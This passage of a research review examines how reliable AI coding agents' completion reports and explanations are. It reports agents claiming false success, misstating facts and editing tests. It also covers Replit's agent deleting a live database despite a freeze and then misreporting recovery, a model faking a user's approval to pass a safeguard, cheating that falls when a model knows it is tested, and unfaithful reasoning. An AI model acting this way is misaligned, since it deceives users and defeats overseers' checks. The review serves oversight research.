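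These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably overstate how dominant overstated success is. Users soon find out when a feature doesn't work, but a wrong explanation of why a fix worked may never cause a problem that leads anyone to question it.

### Real work behind two false reports

In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to fix a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, then reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them.

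The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the report, the agent looked at the routine again and found the fault. The instructions for creating the tables were in SQL, the language most databases use, and the routine processed them in chunks. A chunk might have looked like this:

```sql
-- Remembers where the last run stopped
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER, position INTEGER);
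```

The two hyphens mark the first line as a comment. The routine discarded any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did, so it created no tables. The agent had made the edit it described, and a reviewer would have found the new calls in the diff. But the reviewer would have had to read the routine, or run it and check the database, to see that the claim about the tables was false.

In the other case, a pull request conflicted with recent changes to the main program. The contributor had opened it from a fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent combined the two sets of changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed (uploaded) the commit to the shared site and reported "Done."

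The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked which branch the pull request followed and pushed to a branch of that name, but nothing changed. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the commit there, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new commit and was ready to merge.

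The combined code passed its tests, but the tests couldn't show where the agent had sent it. A supervisor who asked for proof that the tests had passed would have received it and still been wrong about whether the job was finished.

A health check can mislead in the same way. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed its health check, but it was still running the previous version because the new one hadn't started yet. A user who believed the report would have thought the fix was protecting the service.

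These cases suggest that asking agents for more evidence isn't enough if the evidence doesn't bear on the claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state which version they checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. For the plugin, they propose reporting the 19-millisecond result from the stand-in and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". They haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

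### How many reports contain an unsupported claim

Complaints can't show how common false reports are, so Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions. Of these, 435 had a usable work report, and they chose one from each. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and work record that came before it, and another verified the results. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because it hadn't been tested.

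They found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The unsupported claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. The researchers later tested an automatic detector on 409 of the reports, and the published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in that test, or one in five, were unsupported. Reports with one or two unsupported claims account for at most 148 of these, so the 57 reports with three or more must contain roughly 70%. A reader who finds two unsupported claims in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

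Yang and colleagues warn that the 37.24% is "not a corpus-wide prevalence estimate". They took one report from each session, so a report in a session with twenty was much less likely to be selected than the only report in a session. The sample also favours sessions with good records. The researchers couldn't settle every claim, and they counted the unsettled ones as if nothing were wrong with them, which tends to make the figure too low. On the other hand, the second researcher checked the first one's labels instead of labelling the reports independently, so some overly strict judgments could have remained, which would make the figure too high.

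The figure also doesn't distinguish small errors from serious ones. In one of the sampled reports, the agent got a count wrong, but its comparison of two folders was still usable. Baumann and colleagues cite another analysis of SWE-chat, a search for severe cases, in which agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. The two results are compatible, because most unsupported claims may do little harm. For someone deciding how closely to check an agent's reports, the higher rate matters if later agents will treat every sentence as fact, while the lower one is closer to the risk of a serious incident.

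Many unsupported claims also seem to pass without a complaint. There were 1,221 complaints about false reports in 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, so at most 21% of those sessions had one. Yet the researchers found an unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled, even though they checked only one report per session. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions and may not have covered the same sessions. Some users will also have noticed the error and fixed it themselves without complaining.

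### The cost of correcting a report

Yang and colleagues traced what happened next in up to 286 cases where users challenged a false report. They counted every action that addressed the disputed claim, including finishing or repairing the work.

| | Mean | Median | Longest tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | about 9 or more |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | about 86 or more |
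| Recorded time in minutes | 12.7 | 5.6 | about 32 or more |

The typical correction was short, but a few long ones raised the averages. Recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool runs but not the gaps before each user message, when the user might have been reading the answer, testing the program or doing something else. It is therefore unknown how much human attention each correction took.

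False reports cause only part of this delay and extra work. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to push the commit to the fork even if it had reported that the pull request still had conflicts. The false report added the delay before the user noticed and the work of discovering that the push had gone to the wrong place. To measure how much false reports add, researchers would need to compare similar failures that agents did and didn't report correctly.

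Users were also less happy in these sessions. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, detected dissatisfaction in 40% of user messages, compared with 18% in other sessions. Without the messages in which users first challenged a report, the figure was still 31%. But the software often still didn't work, which would annoy users whether or not the agent had been honest about it.

All this harm comes from errors that users caught during the session. If a user believes a false report and merges the change, the repair may come weeks later and involve other people, and the session log won't show it. The most harmful cases may therefore be missing.

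### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit gave a false report about damage it had done. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it on social media. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so even though Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change.

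The agent admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin later wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and improvements to the rollback system.

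Unlike most of the false statements in Yang and colleagues' study, the one about the rollback made the situation sound worse than it was. It could still have done great harm if Lemkin had believed it, because he might have given up on recoverable data or overwritten it while trying to rebuild the database.

A single case like this can show that such a failure is possible and which safeguards would have limited the damage. Separate databases would have protected the live data whatever the agent did or said. But the case can't show how often agents make such false statements, or whether Replit's agent made more of them than others did. The public hears about an incident when the damage is dramatic and the user has an audience, and rarely hears about an agent that gives correct advice on restoring a database.

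The public accounts also don't establish why the agent gave the answer it did about recovery. Fortune reports Lemkin's view that the agent may have made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. A full work record might show whether the agent had tried the rollback, read about it or checked nothing. The agent said it deleted the data because it panicked when it saw empty results, but that may not be the real reason. Lemkin told Fortune that if the same thing happened again, he would challenge what the agent told him.

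## Agents' completion claims checked against known outcomes

Researchers often can't tell from session logs whether an agent's claim was true, because nobody recorded what the finished work should look like. They can tell with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks designed so that a program can check the results, such as whether a database now contains a refund. Researchers let an agent attempt each task, run the check, and compare the outcome with what the agent said. This lets them find false claims that a user might never notice and measure how often agents admit failure.

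However, the check covers the whole task, not each sentence the agent writes. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and reports that it has cancelled a booking, its report is true even though it failed the task.

### Failures that agents report as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines "false success" as a failed run in which the agent reports success. Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program plays the customer. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

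Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard, then used text patterns to sort the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a claim of success. Wording such as "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a person, marked an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. A human reader checked a sample of 200 messages, none of them labeled ambiguous, and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

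| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

In the airline and retail tasks, agents reported success in nearly half of the runs that failed, or about a tenth of all runs. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model wrote long chains of reasoning about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

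In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, so an agent that asked whether the phone now worked might be told that it didn't. Advani suggests that such independent checks discourage false claims, but warns that the evidence is limited. Only one domain worked this way, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from the rest in other ways.

The highest rate, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Advani calls its agents coding agents because they write code to operate the apps, but they don't build software for later use. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so its claim needs no interpretation. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

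This figure covers two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever had happened. The figure also leaves out 1,042 runs in which the included agents stopped without recording a status. If all of those runs failed, false successes made up 49% of failures. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents misreport their work.

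In the same data, reports of failure were reliable. The two designs recorded "fail" 454 times, and the task had failed every time. They recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those records were false.

### Why model judges missed false successes

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's work and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 200 tau2-bench runs. Nearly half of the runs were false successes, and the rest were real ones. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that judgment.

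Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Liu and colleagues used for commit messages. Here it measures how often a judge rates a false success as more suspect than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, and many scores were close to 0.5. Giving the judges the benchmark's own list of expected actions didn't raise the best score, which was 0.64.

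Advani attributes the judges' mistakes to treating confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failure 0.27 to 0.36 more likely when the agent admitted failure than when it made a confident claim. Wording therefore influences the judges, but it can't fully explain their mistakes, because the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges were older than several of the agents they assessed, and newer models might do better.

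The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, but the test was flawed because a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. The judge had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run was either a false success or an admitted failure. The right answer was therefore always "no", and a perfect judge would have given it with the same confidence each time.

### Simple detectors and whether they transfer

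Advani also trained detectors that count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which ones often accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, they scored 0.83 to 0.85. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

A company could use such a detector to choose which runs a person should review. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes and the detector flags the 100 most suspicious. At the accuracy Advani measured, it would find about 50 of the 70 and raise about 50 false alarms.

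The paper reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the runs in the detector's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The gap in AUROC is better evidence for the detector, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of runs that are false successes.

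Advani reports a detector score of 0.95 for AppWorld. The sizes of the test groups add up to the 1,879 failed runs, so the detector separated false successes from admitted failures, which the agent's own status already does perfectly. A supervisor needs to separate false successes from real ones, and the AppWorld score doesn't show whether the detector could do that.

The tau2-bench detectors scored about 0.9 on runs by models that weren't in their training data, but only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest detector's score to 0.83, so a company would have to establish the true outcome of a few hundred of its own runs before using one. Advani didn't test the detectors on reports about software changes, where words such as "refund" wouldn't help. For high-stakes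 work, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly.

### Coding agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to ordinary software development. Coding agents had to build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs while keeping the page layout. The coding agents could test their work on a few visible examples, and the researchers then graded the results on hidden ones. The tasks were very hard. The best of the five models in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19 out of 100 on building an agent from scratch.

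For the tasks that involved building an agent or improving its score, the researchers compared 61 final reports with the work record, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received. This evidence contradicted claims in nine of the 40 reports that asserted completion and in none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

An admission of failure therefore seems to be a good sign, as it was in AppWorld. But this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers looked for false claims of completion, and a report that admits failure makes fewer of them. The sample of 21 reports is also small. Even if 13% of such reports contained a contradiction, a sample of that size would have none about one time in twenty.

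Several of the false reports described checks that the agent had run on something else or had not run at all. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both visible examples, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Qwen3.6 said that a research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations worked. One round earlier, the feedback had shown scores of 5 out of 100 for both examples and no matching citations. In another task, GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file, but the file was unchanged in the delivered version. The improvements were in a later version, which the benchmark had discarded because it scored lower.

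Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if evidence available during the work contradicted it, so failing the hidden examples wasn't enough. In the tasks that started from scratch, agents claimed completion in 23 reports, but only three of the 50 runs scored above 50 out of 100. At least 20 of the 23 reports therefore came from runs that scored 50 or less, yet the researchers counted only six as contradicted.

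The agents that the coding agents had extended also made false claims. In 13 of 33 runs, the extended agent reported at least one outcome that its own logs or the system's state contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but the record showed it had never applied the change. A user can't rely on such an agent's reports even if the coding agent described its own work accurately.

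### Small projects with a tempting shortcut

False reports were much rarer in the small tests described in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026). Each test gives an agent a small project and a one-line instruction. The agent can choose a proper solution or a shortcut that looks finished, and a hidden check shows which one it chose. Parikh ran six scenarios three times each on fourteen configurations, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it.

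Four of the scenarios asked for work that the agent could fake. Most configurations never reported faked work as complete in their 12 runs, but Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. Twelve runs can't rule out an occasional problem, since an agent that did this 10% of the time would still have about a 28% chance of not doing it in any of them.

Parikh also compared each final message with the agent's log of commands and counted the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, deleted or destroyed something without mentioning it, or edited files but wrote almost nothing in the final message. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most configurations never did.

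The agents differed far more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in three of six replies in Google's own software and in all six in another program, OpenCode, so results for a model may not apply to every product that uses it.

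### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour before release. The model was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. However, it was less honest under pressure than recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

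Anthropic found rarer and more serious cases when it monitored internal use. In one, Fable 5.1 tried to delete a job to free computing power, but a check required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the check by quoting an approval that the user had never written. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This figure is not comparable to the share of failures that an agent hides, because most outputs give a model no restriction to work around.

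*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports outside tests of the next version, Fable 5.2, which cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark where Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. But in runs that the graders marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The tentative conclusion is that the two models overclaim by a similar amount.

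Fable 5.2 also cheated less when told it was being tested. In one task, adding a sentence that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%, but the same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. This makes any low rate from a developer's tests harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own analysis found that recognising a test influenced at least one choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Redwood Research's essay on overselling similarly describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as worse in practice than their system cards suggested.

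### Why the rates differ

A person who reads "done" needs to know how often that claim is false. This depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how it reports failure. Let *s* be the share of tasks that succeed and *f* the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If it always reports its real successes, then:

```
share of success claims that are false = (1 - s) * f / (s + (1 - s) * f)
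```

Suppose two agents each report half of their failures as successes. If one succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the other at 30%, about 5% of the first agent's success claims are false, compared with 54% of the second's. The table applies this calculation to the benchmarks, assuming that every successful tau2-bench run ended with a claim of success.

| Source | False claims | Share of failures | Share of success claims |
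|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | 616 | 36% of 1,730 | 7% of 8,762 |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,425 | 76% of 1,879 with a status | 71% of 2,014 |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 | No pass mark | 23% of 40 |

A model can make fewer false claims by failing less often, even if it is no more likely to admit a failure. This may explain some of the improvement in Anthropic's audit. Task difficulty can also change how agents report their failures. In AppWorld, agents reported success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

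The studies also define false claims differently. Advani counts a message as false if it contains a phrase that signals success but the task failed. Wang and colleagues count a claim as false only if evidence from the work itself contradicts it. Parikh's lowest rates cover only agents that took a particular shortcut. Yang and colleagues found an unsupported claim in 37% of reports from real sessions, but they checked every statement, not just whether the agent had finished.

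None of these rates will transfer directly to a particular team's work. A team could estimate its own rate by having someone test a random sample of the tasks its agents reported as done, without reading the agents' reports.

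## Whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons

An agent may cite the service's guidelines as its reason for choosing three tries when it actually copied the number from a nearby function. That explanation is unfaithful even if the guidelines do recommend three.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that affects a model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Most test the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Many people take this text as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models.

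### A hint in the prompt

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus. The model answers C, which is correct. The researcher asks again, adding that an astronomy professor believes the answer is B.

| Answer with the hint | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C | Jupiter spins fastest. | Not counted, because the hint had no visible effect |
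| B | The professor is an expert, so B is probably right. | Faithful |
| B | Mars is small, so it spins quickly. | Unfaithful, because the hint is missing |

The researcher repeats this with many questions and calculates a rate:

```
faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint
                    / all answers changed by the hint
```

If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning credits it in 12 of those, the rate is 40%.

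Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put misleading cues in prompts, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The cues changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their reasoning. In Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, rewording it or adding mistakes. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

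### How often models mention the hint

In one large test of this kind, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 models with downloadable weights. Hints pointing to a wrong answer changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Chen and colleagues reported much lower rates in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests that the results differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the two tests.

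The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. For hints that cited a professor, one of Young's methods accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes" and classified 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful. Young's main judge, a language model that also checked whether the answer depended on the hint, rated 53.9% as faithful. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how honest a particular model is, but they show that reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

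How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true of coding, explanations will most often leave out ordinary influences, such as a neighbouring function that the agent copied.

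The difference between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for code review, because reviewers usually see only the final text. In a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), counted 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. The prompts didn't ask the models what influenced their choice of answer, so many of these omissions may just be brevity, but someone who reads only the answer still doesn't learn about the hint.

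Hint tests may become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that these tests rely on a weakness that better models will lose. They quote Anthropic's statement, made about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In a 2026 replication, Dhoot tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 60 questions each and found that all of them still had the weakness. Each model chose the wrong answer suggested by a simple hint, without mentioning the hint, more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

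### Reasons that nobody planted

Real prompts rarely contain a planted wrong answer, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. Some models answered "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must have justified an answer that the model favoured for some other reason. GPT-4o-mini showed such a pattern in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

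Arcuschin and colleagues also found solutions to competition mathematics problems that reached the answer through a clearly illogical step presented as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on 13 of 69 problems, and on 5 of 114 when it reasoned at length first. When shown its own solutions in a new session, the standard version identified a bad step in all 13. It also wrongly flagged its solutions to 40 other problems, so only about a quarter of the solutions it flagged had a bad step. The researchers consider written reasoning more useful for flagging suspect answers than for certifying good ones.

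Both kinds of test infer the cause from a model's behaviour. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic instead examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The model probably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

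*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, reports that on a harder problem the same model wrote that it had used a calculator, but its internal activity showed only a guess, and its answer was wrong. Tracing a model's internal activity takes a lot of work for each example, so it can't show how often the method a model states differs from the one it uses.

The explanation of 36 + 59 is unfaithful but still useful, because carrying the 1 is a correct way to add and anyone can use it to check the answer.

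### When the task needs the reasoning

A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so what it writes may have little to do with the answer. But it may be unable to solve a long problem without notes, in which case the important steps should appear in them. For this reason, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) proposes treating chain of thought more as a scratchpad for the model's work than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

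Dhoot's replication tested this idea, following an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. Some hints required a calculation. One gave the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Models silently followed such hints at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers without a hint. When they used one, they generally wrote out the calculation.

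Dhoot notes that models may have been unable or less inclined to use the harder hints. But in another test with several kinds of puzzle, models left the hint out of their reasoning in less than 30% of cases for every combination of model and puzzle. This included puzzles they could solve without writing anything, so necessity isn't the only reason models mention influences in their reasoning.

Another approach is to plant an error in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led Google's small model Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, the easiest problems, where its answers mostly did not depend on the altered step. The rate rose to 22.3% on general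 exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

The researchers altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so the three figures aren't fully comparable. But when they also altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems, the rate rose to 64.5%. Some of the wrong answers on hard problems may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the planted error. The models were also small and old, with at most nine billion parameters. The experiment supports the claim that written reasoning affects the answer more when the task is hard, but it doesn't show that the text includes every influence on the answer.

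Mayne and colleagues measured something closer to what a reader wants, which is whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their explanations. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

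```
gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without)
       / (1 - accuracy without)
```

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because accuracy rose by 5 of the 20 percentage points it could have risen. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

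Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. None of the questions involved code.

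In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava raise a separate objection, that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short text must leave out some of what happened inside the model. For some models, other tests judged more than half of the reasoning the hint test had marked unfaithful to be faithful. When the researchers allowed more attempts, the hint appeared up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair defence of the models, but it helps reviewers less, because they normally get one explanation and need to know about the influence missing from it.

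The case for reading a model's written reasoning also weakens as models learn to do more without it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said the model could complete a much larger range of tasks without written reasoning. It may therefore leave out steps that earlier models had to write down.

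### Explanations of code

Few studies test faithfulness on code. The most direct test of an agent's stated reason for a patch would be to change what that reason cites, rerun the task many times and see whether the patch changes. The closest studies each do part of this.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts and sampling 30 new responses each time. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script that contained this function:

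```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, despite what its parameter names suggest. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it. A reviewer could catch the false description by reading the function, but the researchers needed an experiment to find its cause.

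In another of their cases, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The prompt had a rule to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule the model pointed out that the file was missing. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. The researchers also gave a second model three tools that read the target model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change the behaviour.

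*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on patches written by agents. The researchers studied 400 runs by four models on real programming tasks. They chose open-weight models because commercial developers typically hide their models' full reasoning. They traced defects in 127 of the 188 failed patches to a false statement in the reasoning.

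In one run, the agent had to reserve certain tags in the forum software NodeBB for privileged users. In its reasoning, it considered whether capital letters should matter and settled on "Probably exact." NodeBB converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

To confirm such links, the researchers returned each agent to the point just before it submitted its patch, corrected one false statement and asked for a revision. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 attempts (89.0%). This is some evidence that the false statements caused the defects, but not the proof that Wang and colleagues take it to be, because an agent told how NodeBB stores tags would probably fix the problem however it had arisen. Correcting the statement when it first appeared would better test whether it caused the defect, although the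 new patch might then differ too much to compare with the old one.

Reading the reasoning would catch some of these defects but also raise many false alarms. About 97% of the successful runs also contained at least one false statement, which usually did no harm because the agent later corrected it or the patch didn't depend on it. In 61 of the failed runs, the researchers found no false statement behind the defects. For example, one agent correctly planned to move a function to a new file, but deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one.

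Written reasoning can also contain admissions that a reviewer would want to see. One agent left a known side effect in its code because "tests won't check". The patch passed its tests, so the reasoning was the only sign that the agent had knowingly left the work incomplete.

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, hand-labelled 1,756 explanations of model-written repairs. In one case, the model attributed the bug to a line returning the wrong text, but the text was correct and the real fault was a missing check for an empty value. The accompanying patch passed all the tests but was wrong. The labels record whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is the model's real reason. These can differ because an agent can find the right fix by imitation and then explain the bug correctly.

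### What a reviewer can check

An explanation of a change usually combines several kinds of statement. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) uses a scheme whose categories include the need for a change, the constraints on it and the alternatives developers considered. The table applies some of these categories to the retry function.

| Statement | What would settle it |
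|---|---|
| The function makes at most three tries. | The code |
| Requests had been timing out. | The service's logs |
| The guidelines recommend three tries. | The guidelines |
| Waiting between tries would have been too slow. | A timed comparison of both versions |
| The agent chose three because of the guidelines. | Repeated runs with different guidelines |

A reviewer can check the first four without knowing how the agent works. The number three is a sound choice if the guidelines recommend it and apply to this service, even if the agent copied it from elsewhere. Unfaithful explanations therefore harm code review less than the hint experiments might suggest, as long as the reviewer checks the facts and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its motives.

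Checking the last row requires an experiment. Someone could give the agent the task 30 times with guidelines that recommend three tries, and 30 times with guidelines that recommend five. If the agent wrote three in nearly every run of both groups, the guidelines didn't determine the number. One rerun wouldn't be enough, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. This much work makes sense for a company deciding how far to trust an agent, but hardly for reviewing a single pull request.

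The real reason matters more when the facts are missing, as they often are when an agent changes a test. Suppose a test requires an error after the third timeout, but the agent's new code tries five times. The agent changes the test to expect five tries and says the old limit was outdated. The diff would look the same whether the agent had read about a new limit or had changed the test only because it failed.

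If the reviewer finds a document that sets the limit at five, the edit is right whether or not the explanation gives the agent's real reason. Without such a document, the explanation is the only support for the edit, and a model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The work record may show whether the agent opened any document about the limit before it edited the test, and whether the test had just failed. If the agent cites a document that it never opened and was not in its instructions, the document is unlikely to be the real reason. If it did open the document, the explanation may be true but is still unproven.

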